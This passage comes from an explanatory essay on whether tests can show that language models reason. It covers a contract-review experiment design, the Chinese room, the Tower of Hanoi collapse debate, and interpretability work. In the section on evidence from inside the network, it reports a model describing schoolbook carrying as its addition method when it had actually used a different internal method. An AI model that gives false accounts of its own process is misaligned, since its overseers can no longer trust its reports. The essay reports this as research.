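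4. It shuffles the 480 replies. Readers who don't know which version a reply is about see the reply and the number of the clause, and record whether the reply says that this clause is wrong or must change.
5. In further conversations, it asks a practical question about each version, such as whether the customer has to pay before the tests are over. The answer here is yes for the altered version and no for the clean one. In half the contracts, the question is worded so that these answers are the other way round.
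6. Lawyers review the same contracts with the same instructions, in batches small enough to keep them from tiring. Each lawyer sees only one version of any contract, since they would remember the other one. The model can see both if its memory is switched off.

The readers record the content of each reply without judging whether it is correct. This avoids the error GPT-5.4 made when it graded control items as if they contained a conflict. Replies may also object to the payment clause for unrelated reasons, but this should happen equally often in both versions, so subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect of those objections.

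The consultancy should also include about 20 contracts with an obvious error, such as a fee of "£40,000 (fourteen thousand pounds)". If the model misses most of these, the cause is most likely a problem with the set-up, such as a file that didn't load.

### How many contracts

The number of contracts depends on the smallest difference the consultancy wants to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each version needs about

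n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell a model that flags 80% of altered contracts and 60% of clean ones from a model that flags both equally often:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.4

So the consultancy needs about 80 contracts of each kind. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

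| Rates to tell apart | Contracts needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | about 20 |
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

The same figures apply to comparing the model's hit rate with the lawyers', or one model's with another's. The formula assumes the two groups contain unrelated contracts. Matched versions usually require fewer contracts, because each contract is compared with itself, so 80 is a cautious choice.

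### Which result supports which claim

| Objections to the clause | Practical questions | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both versions | At chance | The model objects to contracts in general, and the planted error made no difference |
| Equally common in both versions | Mostly right for both versions | The model can work out what the clauses require but doesn't use this when it reviews a contract |
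| Much more common in altered versions | At chance | The model can spot conflicting clauses, but perhaps by a shortcut |
| Much more common in altered versions | Mostly right for both versions | The model can work out what several clauses together require in contracts like these |

The last row is what the consultancy hoped for, and it comes close to the announcement, but it doesn't cover everything people mean by understanding contracts. A lawyer also knows which terms a court won't enforce and which ones the other side will refuse to sign, and this experiment tests neither. Still, if the lawyers in the comparison caught 60% of the conflicts and the model caught 55%, it would be odd to say that only the lawyers understand contracts.

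Someone trying to debunk a chatbot's reasoning because it missed a planted error needs to run the same experiment. A single miss is consistent with both the first and second rows of the table, and with a good model missing the error by chance.

### A version that takes an afternoon

Practitioners can fairly object that they have a tool to choose by Friday and no lawyers to spare. Submitting the contracts is cheap, since a short program can do it, but writing and checking 80 pairs takes days. A smaller version keeps the requirements that remove the likeliest rival explanations:

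1. Write down what will count as catching an error, and how many false alarms would be too many.
2. Take 20 passages from your own contracts and plant one error in a copy of each, choosing the kind of error you worry about.
3. Paste all 40 passages into separate conversations in random order, with the same neutral request.
4. Have a colleague score the replies without knowing which passages contain errors.

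Suppose the model flags 16 of the 20 altered passages and 2 of the 20 clean ones. Its selectivity is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.84. With 80 pairs and the same rates, the interval would narrow to 0.57 to 0.79.

Another check needs no statistics software. It uses only the pairs in which the model flagged exactly one version. If the error makes no difference, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, because the model is as likely to have flagged the clean version as the altered one. With six such pairs, the chance that the model flagged the altered version in all of them would then be 1 in 64.

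This is enough to support a claim such as "with this request, the chatbot flags this kind of error in our contracts and leaves most clean passages alone". A firm could reasonably use that to decide whether to use the chatbot as a second reader. The firm should expect a larger share of the chatbot's flags to be false alarms in real work, where far fewer than half of passages contain errors. Twenty pairs are too few to rank two similar chatbots, and without the practical questions or a human baseline, they provide little evidence about understanding.

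Someone with only ten minutes to prepare a demonstration can at least submit the clean contract too and check whether the chatbot raises the same objection.

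## Whether behaviour can show that a model truly reasons

Suppose the consultancy runs its contract experiment properly and the chatbot passes. It objects to the altered clauses but not the clean ones, and it answers the practical questions correctly. Two thought experiments suggest that even this wouldn't show that the chatbot reasons or understands.

### The lookup table and the Chinese room

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible hour-long typed conversation. Whenever the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. It could talk for an hour about anything, but it only looks up matches, so any intelligence in its replies came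 from the people who decided which conversations were sensible. Block concluded that two systems could behave identically in every situation even though only one was intelligent.

A year earlier, John Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules would have nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

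Block objects to one kind of program and could accept another, whereas Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every program. The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. But people are unaware of much that goes on in their own heads, so the system might understand Chinese even if the man does not.

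The Chinese room argument is also more about understanding than reasoning. If the questions are logic puzzles and the rules lead to the right answers through valid steps, someone or something in the room has drawn inferences, even if nobody there knows what the puzzles are about.

### What success on new questions rules out

Nobody could build Block's machine. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument needs only a conceivable machine, so this doesn't refute it. But testers deal with real programs, which have limited storage. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to pick two 20-digit numbers, so a program that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs can't have stored the answers and must be working them out somehow.

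Success on varied new questions is therefore evidence about a program's process as well as its answers. It narrows down the possible processes but doesn't show which one the program uses, since a shortcut may work for every kind of question the tester thought of.

### The view that nothing more is at stake

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected people to start speaking of thinking machines without anyone objecting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that there is little more to having beliefs and goals than behaving in ways we can reliably predict by assuming them. On such views, if a model passes every fair test of reasoning, there is no further question of whether it truly reasons.

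*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) defends a version of this position. Rapaport compares the Turing test to a televised cooking contest, where the result depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. Ordinary users who chat with a model readily accept it as intelligent, but experts who probe it do not, because they look for abilities such as planning, revising beliefs and learning from experience. Rapaport lists 18 such requirements and advises judges to err on the side of disbelief. He acknowledges that models may already meet some of them. His claim that models only react to prompts no longer describes current agents well.

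He is also inconsistent about whether process matters. He writes that how a system produces its output is irrelevant to the verdict, but then discounts models' inferences because they don't come from a dedicated reasoning module, which a judge couldn't know from the output alone.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Sceptics more often argue from failure. The best-known recent example is Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Its experiment was far better controlled than an informal test. The researchers used four puzzles they could enlarge without changing the rules, stated the rules in the prompt, analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

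In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 and 8 take 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks when it could write intermediate steps, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon got almost nothing right. Near that point they also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

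Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed the results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

The most damaging reply concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the experiment had marked models wrong for not solving these impossible versions. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them, and replied that most of the models they tested had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

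Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of answers, but this explanation is weaker. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and accuracy collapsed with fewer disks than that. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no truncated answers in its Hanoi runs. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes end an answer before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which stopping early does not explain.

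Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they did very well in a small number of trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found some support for each side. The model still failed at Hanoi from about eight disks on, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. But it reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of a puzzle can be a poor guide to its difficulty.

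### How a steady error rate produces a collapse

It is tempting to read a sudden collapse as the point where reasoning gives out. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles and made this assumption explicit. They expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and reliance on shortcuts to produce an abrupt drop. But suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right with the same probability p, whatever the number of disks. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is then

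p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Utsho and colleagues give the formula for this calculation and note that it produces a sharp collapse, so an abrupt drop can't distinguish reasoning from shortcuts the way they hoped.

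Real errors are not independent of one another. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose instead that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up during a task and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, one for the amount of noise (r) and one for the number of ways the model can plausibly go wrong. If the second is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

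accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. To test the idea, they gave three models ten disks with shuffled labels and an explicit rule for choosing each move, so the models did not have to work out a solution. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly as the formula predicted. The formula also fitted most of their seven other tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

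Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors, not from a failure of reasoning. A sceptic can accept the formula but reject the conclusion, because many people would count carrying out steps reliably as part of reasoning. The blogger Sean Goedecke would not, and he objects that such puzzles mostly test whether a model can follow an algorithm as a computer does, as Dubach recounts in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*.

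A system can also get past the collapse without a better model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system handed each move to fresh runs of a small model until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing answer, the right answer wins with probability

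pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a four-vote lead for each move gives about a 99% chance of getting every move right, while taking a single vote per move gives almost no chance. The researchers had divided the task into single moves beforehand, and voting didn't change the model, so its perfect score is no better evidence that it truly reasons than the collapse was evidence that it doesn't.

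The controls in the Apple experiment made it a good measure of how long certain models could follow a procedure without a mistake. The experiment couldn't show whether a model that made a mistake at move 100 was reasoning at move 50. That depends on whether "reasoning" means getting answers, following a certain process or understanding the problem, and on how reliable a model must be to count as reasoning.

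### Evidence from inside the network

If Block is right that the process matters, the next step is to examine it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced this with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". An intermediate step that the model never wrote down therefore helped cause the answer.

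They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, instead of the method it had used.

*When You Tell The AI To "Think," Is It Really Thinking?* (Hex-ko, 2026) describes similar findings from 2024 by Tian Ye, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta. They gave models specially generated school maths problems and found calculation steps inside the models that never appeared in the output.

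Newer work looks at how the calculation unfolds. Gilpin (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied reasoning models on tasks such as Sudoku and mazes. On hard problems, the models' internal states stayed near almost correct solutions for long periods, which would explain why the models take longer on harder problems. There is no reason to expect this behaviour from a lookup table.

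Such evidence can show that an intermediate fact contributed to an answer, that the model used a shortcut, or that its account of its method is false. It can't yet show how a model reasons in general, and it can't settle whether an unusual way of adding counts as reasoning. It also wouldn't affect Searle's argument, because he allowed the program to contain any steps.

Evidence about a model's internal workings also doesn't support the common objection that the model "only" predicts the next word. Rapaport compares this objection to saying that he is only firing neurons when he is writing an essay, even though both descriptions can be true at once.

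### A mathematical breakthrough and a dirty car

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of values to find. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three parts each.

This result avoids most of the weaknesses of informal tests. There was no known answer to recall or give away, as with Knuth's open problem, and a computer checked the proof, so nobody had to judge it by how convincing it sounded. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as a series of valid steps from a starting point to a goal, which describes a correct proof well. One success doesn't show how often the AI fails on comparable problems, but it is very strong evidence that the AI can solve at least some problems that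 need long chains of inference.

Leading models were still making elementary mistakes. Even the best model in Humanity's First Exam repeatedly failed a few simple questions, and in July GPT-5.4 had often overlooked that an errand required something, such as a car, to be at the destination. Together with the refutation of the hypothesis, these mistakes show that current methods of building AI can produce research-level mathematics without reliably producing common sense about errands. They don't show that one system has both the ability and the weakness, because GPT-5.4 is not the system that refuted the hypothesis.

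A similar gap appears within satisfiability, the subject of the proof. Most of the older models that Utsho and colleagues tested failed satisfiability puzzles, the family that includes 3-SAT, from the third of six levels on. Solving such a puzzle by hand means keeping track of many conditions at once, whereas finding a faster algorithm for all such puzzles takes a new idea. Someone who had seen only the puzzle scores would probably not have expected the breakthrough.

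### A single verdict or a profile

Results like these are hard to place on a scale from "doesn't reason" to "reasons". Rapaport cites the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who denied that "Can machines think?" is a yes-or-no question. Rapaport adds that words for mental abilities are too vague for a yes-or-no answer. Utsho and colleagues conclude from their puzzles that reasoning is "not a monolithic capability". DeepSeek V3.2, for example, was the only model to solve the hardest level of Rubik's Cube, but it broke down early on puzzles with many interlocking conditions.

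On this view, a tester should report a profile that covers each ability separately, including how large a problem the model can handle and how often it raises false alarms. A profile of GPT-5.4 would show that it has trouble with errands like the car wash but succeeds with other hidden constraints, a difference that a single verdict on its common sense would hide.

There are still reasons to use a single standard. If every failure only shows that a model lacks one more ability, no result can count against the claim that it reasons. People also expect reasoning to carry over to unfamiliar problems, which is what Shojaee and colleagues meant by "generalizable", and a profile of familiar tasks may not measure that. The abilities are also partly related, since models in Kearns's analysis that did well on one set of puzzles tended to do well on others.

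The single standard is most useful when it concerns a particular job. A firm might let a model check contracts alone only if it catches 95% of conflicts in new contracts and objects to fewer than 5% of clean clauses. The model's profile helps the firm decide which other jobs to consider. Neither the standard nor the profile gives the firm a reason to add that the model "truly" reasons. Anyone who claims or denies this should specify a result that would change their mind. On Searle's view, no behaviour could show that a model truly reasons, so a better test won't settle whether he is right.
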